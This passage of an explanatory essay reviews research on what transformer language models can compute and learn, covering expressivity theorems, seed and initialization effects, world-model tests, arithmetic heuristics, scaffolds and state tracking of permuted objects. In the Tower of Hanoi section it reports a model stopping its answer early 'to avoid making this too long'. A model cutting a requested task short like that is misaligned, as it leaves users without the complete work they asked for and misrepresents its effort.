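FIRST shows most clearly how little the theorem implies about ordinary use. Kövér and colleagues call it "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs, yet all their networks learned it. These can both be true because the first bit's share of the attention shrinks as the string grows. If its score is 10 points higher than every other token's, it gets 99.6% of the attention among 100 tokens but only 2.2% among a million. At some length, the output falls below the required margin. Layer normalisation could amplify the remaining signal,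 but almost no weights make it do so at every length. "Unlearnable" therefore means that a fixed network will fail at some length, which doesn't rule out a network that can report the first bit of strings of up to 1,000 bits.

### Whether the theorem covers trained weights

The theorem concerns random weights, but training changes them specifically to find unusual ones. Kövér and colleagues point out that a Bayesian learner could never end up in a set to which it initially gave zero probability, though they acknowledge that gradient descent isn't exactly Bayesian.

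Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) give a more direct argument in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A step of gradient descent maps each point in the space of weights to a new point. They prove that, except on a set of zero volume, this map can stretch and bend small regions but can't flatten them to zero volume. Random starting weights have zero probability of lying in a given set of zero volume, so the same is true of the trained weights after any finite number of steps. If this applied to the transformers that Kövér and colleagues study, training would never produce a network that computes PARITY at every length.

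The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't apply directly to Kövér and colleagues' setup. It assumes smooth operations and a positive ε, whereas Kövér and colleagues use ReLU, which has a corner at zero, and set ε to 0. Someone would have to extend the proof to cover both differences. That seems plausible, but the conclusion would be weaker than it sounds.

The set of weights that compute PARITY has zero volume only when the same weights have to work at every input length. Weights that compute PARITY on 25-bit strings with some margin still do so after any small enough change, so they fill a region with positive volume. Training can reach this region, as it did in Hahn and Rofin's experiments.

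Computers also store weights with limited precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) proves a similar result about training for idealised continuous weights and notes that it may not hold after rounding. A stored network has only finitely many possible settings, and any finite set of points has measure zero, so every saved network belongs to a set of measure zero. To argue against a capacity in a real network, one needs to know how small the region of suitable weights is at the relevant length, not just that it vanishes in the limit.

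### A theorem that rules out too much

Kövér and colleagues prove a broader result for real transformers, which have a positive ε, typically around 0.00001. With that ε, layer normalisation can magnify a difference by at most 1/√ε, or about 316. Changing one bit therefore changes the output by at most C/N, where the constant C doesn't depend on the string. Once N is greater than C/(2ξ), changing one bit can't move the output from "yes" to "no". Changing one bit at a time can turn any string into any other of the same length, so a network that answers every string of that length must give them all the same answer.

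So no function with more than one output can be computed at every input length with a fixed margin. This rules out PARITY and FIRST, and also MAJORITY, which the theorem for ε = 0 did not rule out. Taken literally, the result implies that a language model cannot tell whether a prompt begins with "yes" or "no", but models plainly can.

The proof is correct, but C is enormous. It contains the factor (1 + 1/√ε)^(2L), which is about 10^20 for 4 layers and 10^120 for 24. Even if the other factors in C were small, the proof would guarantee failure only on inputs far longer than any computer could store. A particular network might fail much sooner, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

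The fixed margin also matters, because a network can answer correctly without one. When a network computes MAJORITY by averaging the bits, the lead from one extra 1 shrinks as strings get longer, but in exact arithmetic the answer is still right. A program that picks the most probable token needs only some lead, although in practice the lead must be large enough not to be lost to rounding. A shrinking lead also doesn't mean that the network has lost the information. In billions of comparisons across six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues never found two prompts that led to the same internal state at the last token.

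Before citing a theorem like this one, about unlimited length, against a disputed capacity, one can check whether it also rules out something the model certainly does. If so, the theorem probably rules out the disputed capacity only by adding a requirement, such as unlimited length or a fixed margin, that the original claim never included.

### How the size of the initial weights affects learning

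The theorems don't distinguish between large and small starting weights, but the difference can determine what a network learns. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a number followed by two instructions. Instruction 1 meant "add 5", 2 meant "add 1", 3 meant "subtract 2" and 4 meant "subtract 8". So 50 followed by 1 and 2 should give 56.

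The researchers trained the networks on correct answers for 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of instructions. For the pair (3, 4), they trained the networks on a deliberately wrong answer, which subtracted 6 instead of 10. They left (4, 3) out of training and used it as the test. Given 50, a network that carries out the two instructions in turn should answer 40, while one that treats (4, 3) as the same as (3, 4) should answer 44.

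Networks with small starting weights tended to answer 40, and those with larger ones tended to answer 44. Deep networks with still larger starting weights did badly even on pairs they had seen in training. GPT-2 showed the same trend. The researchers' explanation is that a network that starts with small weights has to build up its complexity during training and stops when it has enough, and learning four separate instructions requires less complexity than learning ten unordered pairs.

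Zhang and colleagues call the first solution reasoning and the second memorising, but the second label seems unfair. Addition gives the same result in either order, so order made no difference in every other pair that the networks saw both ways round. A learner could reasonably infer that it never does. The experiment does establish that two networks can agree on all the training pairs and still compute different functions, and that a setting few people would think to report can determine which function a network computes.

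The shape of the distribution that the starting weights are drawn from can matter too. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) studies whether a two-layer network without attention can learn the parity of all but a few of a string's bits. It proves that gradient descent can learn this function when each starting weight is +1 or −1 at random, up to scale, and that a version of gradient descent with limited precision can't when the weights are drawn from a bell curve.

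The difference has an intuitive explanation. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, and three of them have weights of +1, their sum is 3 or −1 when the number of −1s is even, and 1 or −3 when it is odd, so you can tell the parity from the sum. Weights drawn from a bell curve produce no such pattern. Teney and colleagues found that a complex starting function didn't help, but these two cases show that their finding can't be generalised to all starting weights.

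### Abilities that depend on the random seed

Two training runs can differ even if they use the same architecture, data and distribution of starting weights. The program generates its random choices from a number called the seed, which usually determines both the starting weights and the order of the training data.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained large numbers of networks that differed only in their random seeds. One task was to turn statements into questions. The English rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?", and every question in the training data fitted both. For "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move", the English rule gives "Does my unicorn that doesn't sing move?" and the simpler rule gives "Doesn't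 my unicorn that sing does move?" Of 80 six-layer networks, most followed the English rule on nearly every test sentence and some followed the simpler rule every time, so an average over all 80 would describe hardly any of them.

Networks trained on addition split in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, one group of networks mostly succeeded and another mostly failed. The successful group grew gradually as the networks got larger, but someone who trained only one network of each size might have seen a sudden jump and concluded that the ability requires a certain size. There was a real minimum, since single-layer networks never succeeded on longer numbers, however wide they were. But some seeds succeeded at sizes where most still failed.

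The split isn't just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong, because it also appeared when the researchers measured the probability that networks gave to the correct answer. Training loss, the usual measure of progress, doesn't always show such a split. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a small language model with random weights 80 times, and continued training each time. The resulting models fell into separate groups on a multiple-choice test, mainly because some never learned to answer in the required format, but their training losses formed a single smooth cluster.

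Only some of this variation comes from the starting weights. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting weights and data order contributed about equally. To separate their effects, a researcher would have to change one while keeping the other fixed.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used ten seeds for each of five sizes. One prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this. All the models with 160 million or 410 million weights did, but at different points in training. Copying attention patterns from the first saved version that succeeded into the one before it gave the earlier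 version most of the ability. A claim about a model still in training should therefore name the saved version as well as the seed.

A training method can succeed on ten seeds out of ten and still have a substantial failure rate. If a quarter of all seeds failed, ten in a row would still succeed about 6% of the time. Researchers who make a claim about a method, such as "transformers of this size learn to add when trained this way", should therefore report how many seeds they tried, how many succeeded, and whether they chose the seeds in advance or kept only the best run.

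A claim about one finished network doesn't need a success rate across seeds, because people can test the network itself. Knowing that seeds differ still helps them decide what to test. If some seeds lead to the English rule and others to the simpler one, a few sentences like the one about the unicorn that doesn't sing will show which rule a network learned, while thousands of ordinary questions won't. Companies can rarely afford to train their largest models more than once, so claims about those models have to describe the single network that exists. A company that later retrains the model from a new seed should repeat those tests, even if nothing else has changed.

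## How mismatched descriptions come to be proposed

Capacity claims that fail these checks are usually based on good results. Researchers tend to make the same few mistakes when they infer a description from those results. Most of the models in the studies below date from 2025 or earlier, so their failures don't show what current models can do.

### Naming a capacity after a test

Vilas and colleagues point out that researchers often name benchmarks after capacities, such as "language understanding" or "commonsense reasoning", although the tests don't always cover the whole capacity. People then take a high score as proof that the model has the whole capacity.

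For board games, a common test is how often a network's moves are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented version of Connect 4 to show that a program can score highly on this test without tracking the board. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if the column still has room. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

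Networks trained on the board game Othello use a cleverer method, but they still don't fully keep track of the board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks of five designs on lists of moves from Othello games, and all five chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. They also further trained a Mamba network that had learned to predict moves, this time to output the board. It often got some of the discs wrong, yet the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently exactly those on the real one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to choose a legal move, a shortcut that works because different boards can allow the same moves.

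In another experiment, the networks learned from 100 examples to predict a random yes-or-no label assigned to each board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.63 at telling apart boards that allow different moves, but only 0.46 at telling apart boards that allow the same moves. This test measures how a network learns a new task, so the network might contain more information about the board than it uses here.

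Language models can also pass a test without having the capacity the test seems to measure. In the 2024 paper, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people in three seats when the clues settled who sat where. The researchers then gave it pairs of clue lists that left the same arrangements open. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" allows only one arrangement, and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" allows the same one. Any statement consistent with one list is therefore consistent with the other, but GPT-4 treated the two lists alike in only 21% of cases. The measure is strict, because a single disagreement about what could follow fails a pair, but a model that worked out the possible arrangements would pass.

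A theorem about the architecture wouldn't have exposed these mistakes, since a network may well be able to represent an Othello board or three seats. As with BERT's shortcut, the way to find them is to test inputs on which a simpler function would give different answers from the proposed one.

### From the cases tested to every case

Getting nearly every test case right can lead researchers to make claims about how a network handles cases nobody has tested. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, each consisting of a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and some from random walks. The transformers predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The one trained on shortest routes on the unaltered map found the true shortest route for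 97% of new trips.

Someone might conclude that it had learned the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. But a driver with a map can also find the way after a wrong turn. The researchers therefore replaced some of each network's turns with other legal turns, chosen at random, and counted how often it still gave valid directions to the destination:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
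|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The network trained on random walks handled detours well, but even its map was wrong. The map that the researchers reconstructed from its directions had streets with impossible orientations that would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. Occasional random errors by a network with an accurate map don't explain this result. When the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network's own errors, the map they reconstructed was much closer to the real one.

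Even the smaller network, with 89 million weights, had plenty of room for the map, since a list of every street's start, direction and end takes about 36 kilobytes. Following a long list of turns in a single pass is harder, and the next section deals with that kind of problem. The training data give a better reason to doubt that the networks learned the map, because a network that learns only from shortest routes is never penalised for being wrong about where a driver ends up after a detour.

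In the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues ask a similar question about physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned Newton's law or could only predict orbits, as Kepler could.

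Researchers trained the network further to predict forces, and it did badly. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of the network's predictions. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions every time. The five formulas show that the network's predictions didn't follow Newton's law. They don't show that the network contained five laws, because a search for formulas in bad predictions is likely to return something strange.

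Two facts about the implementation already made the claim about Newton doubtful. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit in the training data was an ellipse, and a network could predict the positions equally well by fitting ellipses or by calculating forces. The network also expressed each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, which only covered distances up to 50 times that between the Earth and the Sun, while Newton's law applies at any distance.

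Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the network had failed. Tokens for neighbouring positions start training with unrelated random representations, and even after training, the network's internal map of space was too distorted for calculating distances reliably. They trained new transformers on numerical coordinates instead of tokens, and added noise to the training data to make the networks robust to their own small errors.

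What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they could use for each prediction. One that could use 100 positions represented the ellipse's parameters almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). One that could use only the last two represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well. The ellipse-fitting network also made better long-range predictions, so someone looking for Newton's law who picked the most accurate network would have picked the wrong one. Both methods give the same answers on elliptical orbits, but a tester could distinguish them by adding a third heavy body, because the orbits would then no longer be ellipses.

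### Mistaking many rules for one procedure

People learn to add by working through the digits and carrying, so it is natural to assume that a model that adds correctly does the same. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the neurons of four language models as they answered prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in a single pass. One of them, Llama3-8B, got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right for numbers up to 300. About 200 neurons in each of its later layers were enough to produce most of this performance, and the researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules.

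One neuron, for example, was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose another neuron raises the scores of numbers with a 5 in the tens place, and a third does the same for numbers ending in 8. Each rule fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

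They also checked whether the rules had replaced an earlier method during training. In saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, the rules had built up gradually and already accounted for most of the correct answers in the earliest copy they studied.

None of this refutes the claim that Llama3-8B can add numbers up to 300 with an error rate of 3%. But separate rules for particular ranges and patterns, like a table of sums, give us no reason to expect correct answers for much longer numbers.

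Llama 3 reads any number below 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that the school method needs. Checking this early would have raised doubts that the model uses that method. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read digits one at a time might work differently. They also chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons' activity, so they may have imposed some order of their own.

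### Crediting a model with what a larger system does

Developers often run a language model inside a program called a harness or scaffold, which calls the model many times, stores the results and selects the next prompt. The model and harness together may have a capacity that the model lacks in a single run. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) gives a formal example in which the task is to determine whether a route exists from one point to another in a network of one-way links.

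The harness queries the model only on whether there is a link from one given point to another, which the model can look up in its input. The harness keeps a list of the points it has reached and extends it until the list includes the destination or there are no new points to add. For 100 points, this takes at most 10,000 queries.

If the model has to answer the whole question in one pass, or after a chain of thought whose length grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, it can compute only functions in TC0, under the usual assumptions about precision. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. So unless TC0 contains all of NL, the model can't find routes in networks of every size. No one has proved that TC0 doesn't contain NL, but this is a safer assumption than that TC0 and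 NC1 differ, because NL contains NC1, and so TC0 could contain NL only if TC0 and NC1 were equal.

In this example the harness does nearly all the computation, and a lookup table could replace the model. The same can happen in experiments. Gai and colleagues trained small transformers to simplify arithmetic expressions in 20 steps. Even networks that had learned to write only the first few steps scored highly with a harness. The harness let the network propose 16 versions of each step, then used a checker with access to the answer to pick a correct one, so much of the success was due to the checker. Networks that had learned to write 19 or 20 of the steps did as well without the harness.

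A harness that called the language model Qwen3-1.7B 85 times per problem reached 43.6% accuracy on competition mathematics. It collected independent solutions and had the model combine them in stages until one was left. Gai and colleagues then trained the same model to write out the whole process as one continuous text, and its accuracy levelled off at about 36%. A version with 4 billion weights closed the gap. The theorem doesn't explain this gap directly, because it covers only very short chains of thought and these texts were long.

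To avoid this mistake, anyone who makes a claim should specify the length of the chain of thought, the tools, and any surrounding program, because the results about architectures that apply depend on these details.

### Denying a capacity because of a faulty test

People can also make the opposite mistake and deny a capacity because the test gave the model no chance to show it. For example, in the widely discussed paper *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models that write a long chain of thought before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust.

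In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In another puzzle, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and rearranging blocks. The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size, generally allowing up to 64,000 tokens per answer. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help on the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. They concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities and might face fundamental barriers.

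Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the river crossings were impossible. The larger puzzles used a three-person boat, which allows no solution for six or more pairs. The models therefore scored zero for failing to solve puzzles that had no solution. Checking the function, without reference to the models, would have caught this.

The Tower of Hanoi is solvable at any size, but N disks take at least 2^N − 1 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, which is over the token limit. As Lawsen concedes, most models failed well before that. A solution for 8 disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen attributes these earlier failures to models deliberately cutting long answers short, and one model's output did include a statement that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When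 Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one. But Lawsen ran few trials, and the program is a standard exercise, so a model could have learned it without being able to carry out the moves.

A small, constant error rate could also make accuracy drop suddenly as disks are added. If a model got each token right 99.9% of the time and never corrected a mistake, it would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with 5 disks, 8% of the time with 8 disks and almost never with 10, even though it followed the same procedure at every size. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same point on average, regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after about 100 moves with 10 disks, but before the fiftieth move with 12.

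Later tests separated some of these explanations. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on river crossings that have a solution. With a boat for four, the model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, which took up to 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. On the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the current position, so no single answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Performance was worse when two copies of the model took turns, because they often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

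The number of pieces is also a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles. Tower of Hanoi with ten disks needs 1,023 moves, while Checker Jumping with ten checkers on each side needs 120. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) names three properties that limit what sequence models can learn: how local each change is, how many moves are available and how fast the solution grows. Shojaee and colleagues compared sizes mainly within each puzzle. They also suspected that the models had seen few large river crossings in training.

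The architecture doesn't rule out solving the Tower of Hanoi if a model can write enough tokens. The smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between, only one legal move doesn't involve it. A model could follow these rules one move at a time. The experiments therefore support the claim that particular models from 2025 couldn't reliably carry out the solution beyond about 8 disks, but not a general claim about what models of this kind can learn.

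Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test always lacks the competence being tested. This assumption overlooks auxiliary factors, which are separate from the competence but can mask it, as nerves can in a student taking an exam. Examples include an extra task demand, such as a required answer format, and a limit on the answer's length. No competence could have produced a solution to the impossible river crossings, so failing them isn't an example of masked competence.

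Evaluators may also hold models to a higher standard than they hold people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting nearly perfect performance from a model while overlooking human mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that people in experiments may get instructions and practice trials, while the models they are compared with get neither. Many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake if they had to write down 255 moves without seeing the disks.

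Auxiliary factors could explain away almost any failure, so anyone who blames such a factor should remove it and repeat the test. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did this with answer length on the Tower of Hanoi.

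## A full check of one claim: tracking a changing state

Following a chess game or a running program means keeping track of a situation that changes step by step. A simple claim about this ability is "this language model keeps track of where five objects are after n swaps". Whether the claim is true depends on several details it leaves out.

### Stating the claim

Suppose five objects, A to E, start in alphabetical order in five places, and each move swaps the objects in two places. The input is the list of moves, and the output is the final order. Swapping places 1 and 2 turns ABCDE into BACDE, and then swapping places 2 and 3 gives BCADE. The same two swaps in reverse order give CABDE, so the order of the moves matters. Five objects can be arranged in 120 orders.

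Researchers usually let each move be any rearrangement of the five places, called a permutation, and call the task composing permutations. Allowing only swaps makes correct guesses more likely. A permutation is odd or even according to the number of swaps needed to produce it, so after n swaps only the 60 orders with the same parity as n are possible. A model that only counted the moves could guess the full order correctly once in 60 tries instead of once in 120. If the question is about a single object, a blind guess is right one time in five.

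The system is a transformer that answers in one forward pass, without written steps or tools. The domain could be lists of moves of any length or only lists of up to 1,024 moves, and the result of the check depends on which is chosen.

A laptop can compute the function with one step per move and enough memory for five letters, so the claim passes the check that applies to every machine.

### Why five objects are hard for a fixed number of layers

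David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1, meaning that every other problem in the class can be converted into it. Li, Guo and Andreas chose this task for that reason in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025).

Barrington's method turns a Boolean formula into a list of moves. Let a and b be two permutations that each move all five objects in a single cycle. The formula "x and y" becomes four moves: do a if x is true, do b if y is true, undo a if x is true, undo b if y is true. If x is false, only b and its reversal can remain, and they cancel out. If y is false, a and its reversal cancel out in the same way. If both are true, all four moves happen, and for a suitable choice of a and b they combine into another cycle of all five objects, which can stand for "true" in the next part of the formula. "Not" takes one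 extra cycle, and "or" can be built from "and" and "not".

Each level of the formula makes the list about four times as long, so a formula with 1,024 inputs and ten levels becomes a list of about a million cycles. A cycle of five objects can be done with four swaps, so the argument also covers lists of swaps.

The method fails with three or four objects because the moves always cancel out after a few levels. Li and colleagues explain that TC0 circuits can track three objects by counting swaps modulo 2 and rotations modulo 3.

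A single pass with log N bits of precision stays within TC0, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track five objects through lists of every length unless TC0 = NC1. With fixed precision, it can't do so whether or not TC0 = NC1, because the task includes PARITY, which such a transformer can't compute. If each 1 in a string swaps the objects in places 1 and 2 and each 0 swaps those in places 4 and 5, A and B end up exchanged exactly when the number of ones is odd. The claim about lists of any length is therefore inconsistent with the architecture at fixed precision, and also at log N bits if TC0 ≠ NC1.

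### How many layers 1,024 moves need

For lists of up to 1,024 moves, the architecture is less of an obstacle, because a network can combine neighbouring moves first instead of going through them one at a time. For example, four moves might swap the objects in places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5. Together, the first two swaps send the object in place 1 to place 3 and shift the next two objects forward one place. The last two send the object in place 3 to place 5 and shift the next two forward. Combining these results sends the object in place 1 to place 5 and shifts all the others forward, so ABCDE becomes BCDEA, just as it does when the four swaps are made in order.

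With 1,024 moves, the first round combines 512 pairs and leaves 512 permutations. The second round leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one, which gives the final order. This takes 1,023 combinations, but those in the same round can all happen at once. Each combination is a lookup in a table with 120 × 120, or 14,400, entries.

Each round needs at least one layer, since attention has to fetch the neighbouring result before the feed-forward step can combine the two. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that four layers per round plus five more are enough. For a network that repeats one block of layers, so that the same weights serve every length, their construction uses eight layers per round plus nine more. Their proofs assume about log N bits of precision and attention that goes only to the highest-scoring tokens.

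They also trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 moves, using only the 60 even permutations. For each depth, they took the best of several networks and recorded how far into a list it was still at least 95% accurate. Each doubling of that length took about 4.8 more layers:

| Basis for the estimate | Layers per doubling of length | Layers for 1,024 moves |
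|---|---|---|
| One layer per round | 1 | 10 |
| Proof, separate weights in each layer | 4 | 45 |
| Proof, one repeated block | 8 | 89 |
| Line fitted to trained networks | 4.8 | about 32 |

The last figure is an extrapolation, since the deepest networks had 24 layers and the line puts their limit at about 300 moves. The proofs show how many layers are enough, and a network may need fewer. The first proof shows that 33 layers are enough for 100 moves, but Li and colleagues trained 12-layer networks that handled lists of about that length.

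Making the network wider helps much less. At a depth of six layers, each doubling of the width let Merrill and Sabharwal's networks track only about seven more moves. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of about 4 × 10^44 to track 1,024 moves. The table of combinations shows why the network would have to be so wide. A network that combined four permutations at a time would need only five rounds, but its table would have 120^4, or about 207 million, entries.

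So the claim about 1,024 moves is consistent with a network of 45 layers. These results neither establish the claim nor rule it out for a network with 12 or 24 layers. A network that repeats its layers could handle longer lists by repeating them more times, but only if its procedure keeps working. Le and colleagues note that better results with more repetitions don't establish that it does unless the test uses more repetitions than training did.

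### What trained networks learned

Bingbin Liu and colleagues had already described the pairing method in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). An automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input, so a machine that tracks the arrangement of five objects is an automaton with 120 states. Liu's group called any method that uses far fewer layers than there are steps a "shortcut", even if it is right on every input. Their networks learned shortcuts in training, but these were brittle on unfamiliar inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the earlier proof used different weights for each input length and unusual positional encodings, which left open whether one standard transformer could do the same.

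To find out which methods networks learn, Li and colleagues generated a million lists of 100 random permutations, for three objects and for five. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further to output the arrangement after every move, all in one pass. They considered four methods a network might use: going through the moves one at a time, combining them all within a fixed number of layers, combining neighbouring moves in pairs, or finding the parity first and using pairing for the rest.

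Their main test used two lists that differed only in the first move. They ran the network on one list, but at a given layer they replaced its internal states at the first few positions with those from the other list. Then they checked which list's answer the network gave. In a network that pairs neighbours, the effect of the first move reaches position 2 after one round, position 4 after two and position 8 after three. The number of positions the researchers have to replace should therefore double with each round.

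Some networks showed this pattern, and others showed the pattern expected of a network that finds the parity first. None went through the moves one at a time. Li and colleagues caution that a network using a method must show the matching pattern, but showing the pattern doesn't prove that the network uses that method.

Attention patterns supported the same conclusion. The parity-first networks had attention heads that concentrated on odd permutations, which a network has to count to find the parity. In one such network trained on five objects, two heads favoured odd permutations at more than 80% of the list lengths tested, whereas no head in a pairing network did so at more than 6%.

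Both kinds of network were nearly perfect on lists up to about the length they were trained on, then got abruptly worse. In the parity-first networks, the parity stayed correct on longer lists than the full arrangement did. In the pairing networks, the parity and the full arrangement failed at the same length, and these networks generally generalized better to longer lists.

The order of the training data was sometimes enough to determine which method a network learned. With three objects, the method also depended on the starting weights for Pythia models, which mostly learned the pairing method if they were pretrained on text and the parity-first method if they started from random weights. GPT-2 models split about evenly in both cases. The claim that "Pythia tracks objects by pairing moves" is therefore too broad unless it specifies the starting weights and the seed.

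The success at 100 moves may seem surprising, since transformers have so much trouble with PARITY and the full task is just as sensitive. Changing any one move always changes the final arrangement. Training on the arrangement after every move probably made the difference, because the networks could master short lists first and then extend what they had learned. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026), six-layer transformers were trained to add numbers and keep only the remainder. Those trained only on final answers failed on all but the shortest and simplest versions of the task.

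Training on every intermediate arrangement isn't always enough, though. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small four-layer transformers this way from random weights, and after a short initial stretch the networks kept only the parity. In lists of five-object permutations, they gave an arrangement with the right parity between 79% and 99.99% of the time from the 17th move onwards. When the parity was right, the arrangement itself was right only about 1.66% of the time. That is one in 60, no better than picking at random from the 60 arrangements, out of 120, that have the right parity.

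Zhang and Li found that beyond the initial stretch, shuffling the earlier moves barely changed such networks' predictions. They also proved that for three or more permutations of five objects, parity is the only fact about the final arrangement that a method that ignores order can always get right. A tester can use this by swapping two early moves whose order matters, which changes the correct answer but not the answer of a network that ignores order.

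Some of the failure may come from the architecture, since four rounds of pairing cover only 16 moves. But even with longer training on an easier task with four objects, the network was reliable for only nine moves after five million updates. Recurrent networks did much better. All six that Zhang and Li trained with a suitable learning rate on the 60 even permutations learned to track them almost perfectly, although one later lost the ability.

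In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned lists of permutations into computer programs that print some of their variables along the way. Transformers still failed at the task in this form, while suitable recurrent networks succeeded.

All these networks were trained specifically on permutations. The original claim seems to be about a general-purpose model, and the evidence for such models is weaker. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested gemma-4-26b on stories in which swaps move three to five named objects, without letting it write out intermediate steps. When the model got the resulting locations wrong, it could still report the last swap, so it had read the moves but hadn't combined them correctly.

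Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used stories about objects in seven boxes. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the contents of the boxes from CodeLlama-13B's internal states just before it answered a question about one box. For objects that the story had mentioned, probes for that box were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was 50%. Probes trained to identify which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time. The model seemed to collect the relevant facts once it reached the question, rather than keeping a record of all the boxes beforehand.

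This method can work when the story names each object as it moves, but it can also fail. When an object left a box, the model suppressed that object's name everywhere. Tang and colleagues predicted new mistakes from this finding, and the model made them. The researchers suspect that explicit names make step-by-step tracking less likely. In the five-object task, by contrast, a move can refer only to places, so finding an object's last mention wouldn't be enough.

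### A version of the claim that fits

The verdict depends on the length of the list, the depth of the network and whether it may write intermediate steps:

| Claim about five objects | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One pass, fixed depth, lists of any length | Impossible at fixed precision; with log N bits, impossible unless TC0 = NC1 |
| One pass, 45 layers, up to 1,024 moves | Possible, but training has to find the weights |
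| One pass, 12 layers, up to about 100 moves, after training on lists of that length | Some networks do it |
| A written arrangement after every move, as far as the context allows | Possible, but mistakes can add up |

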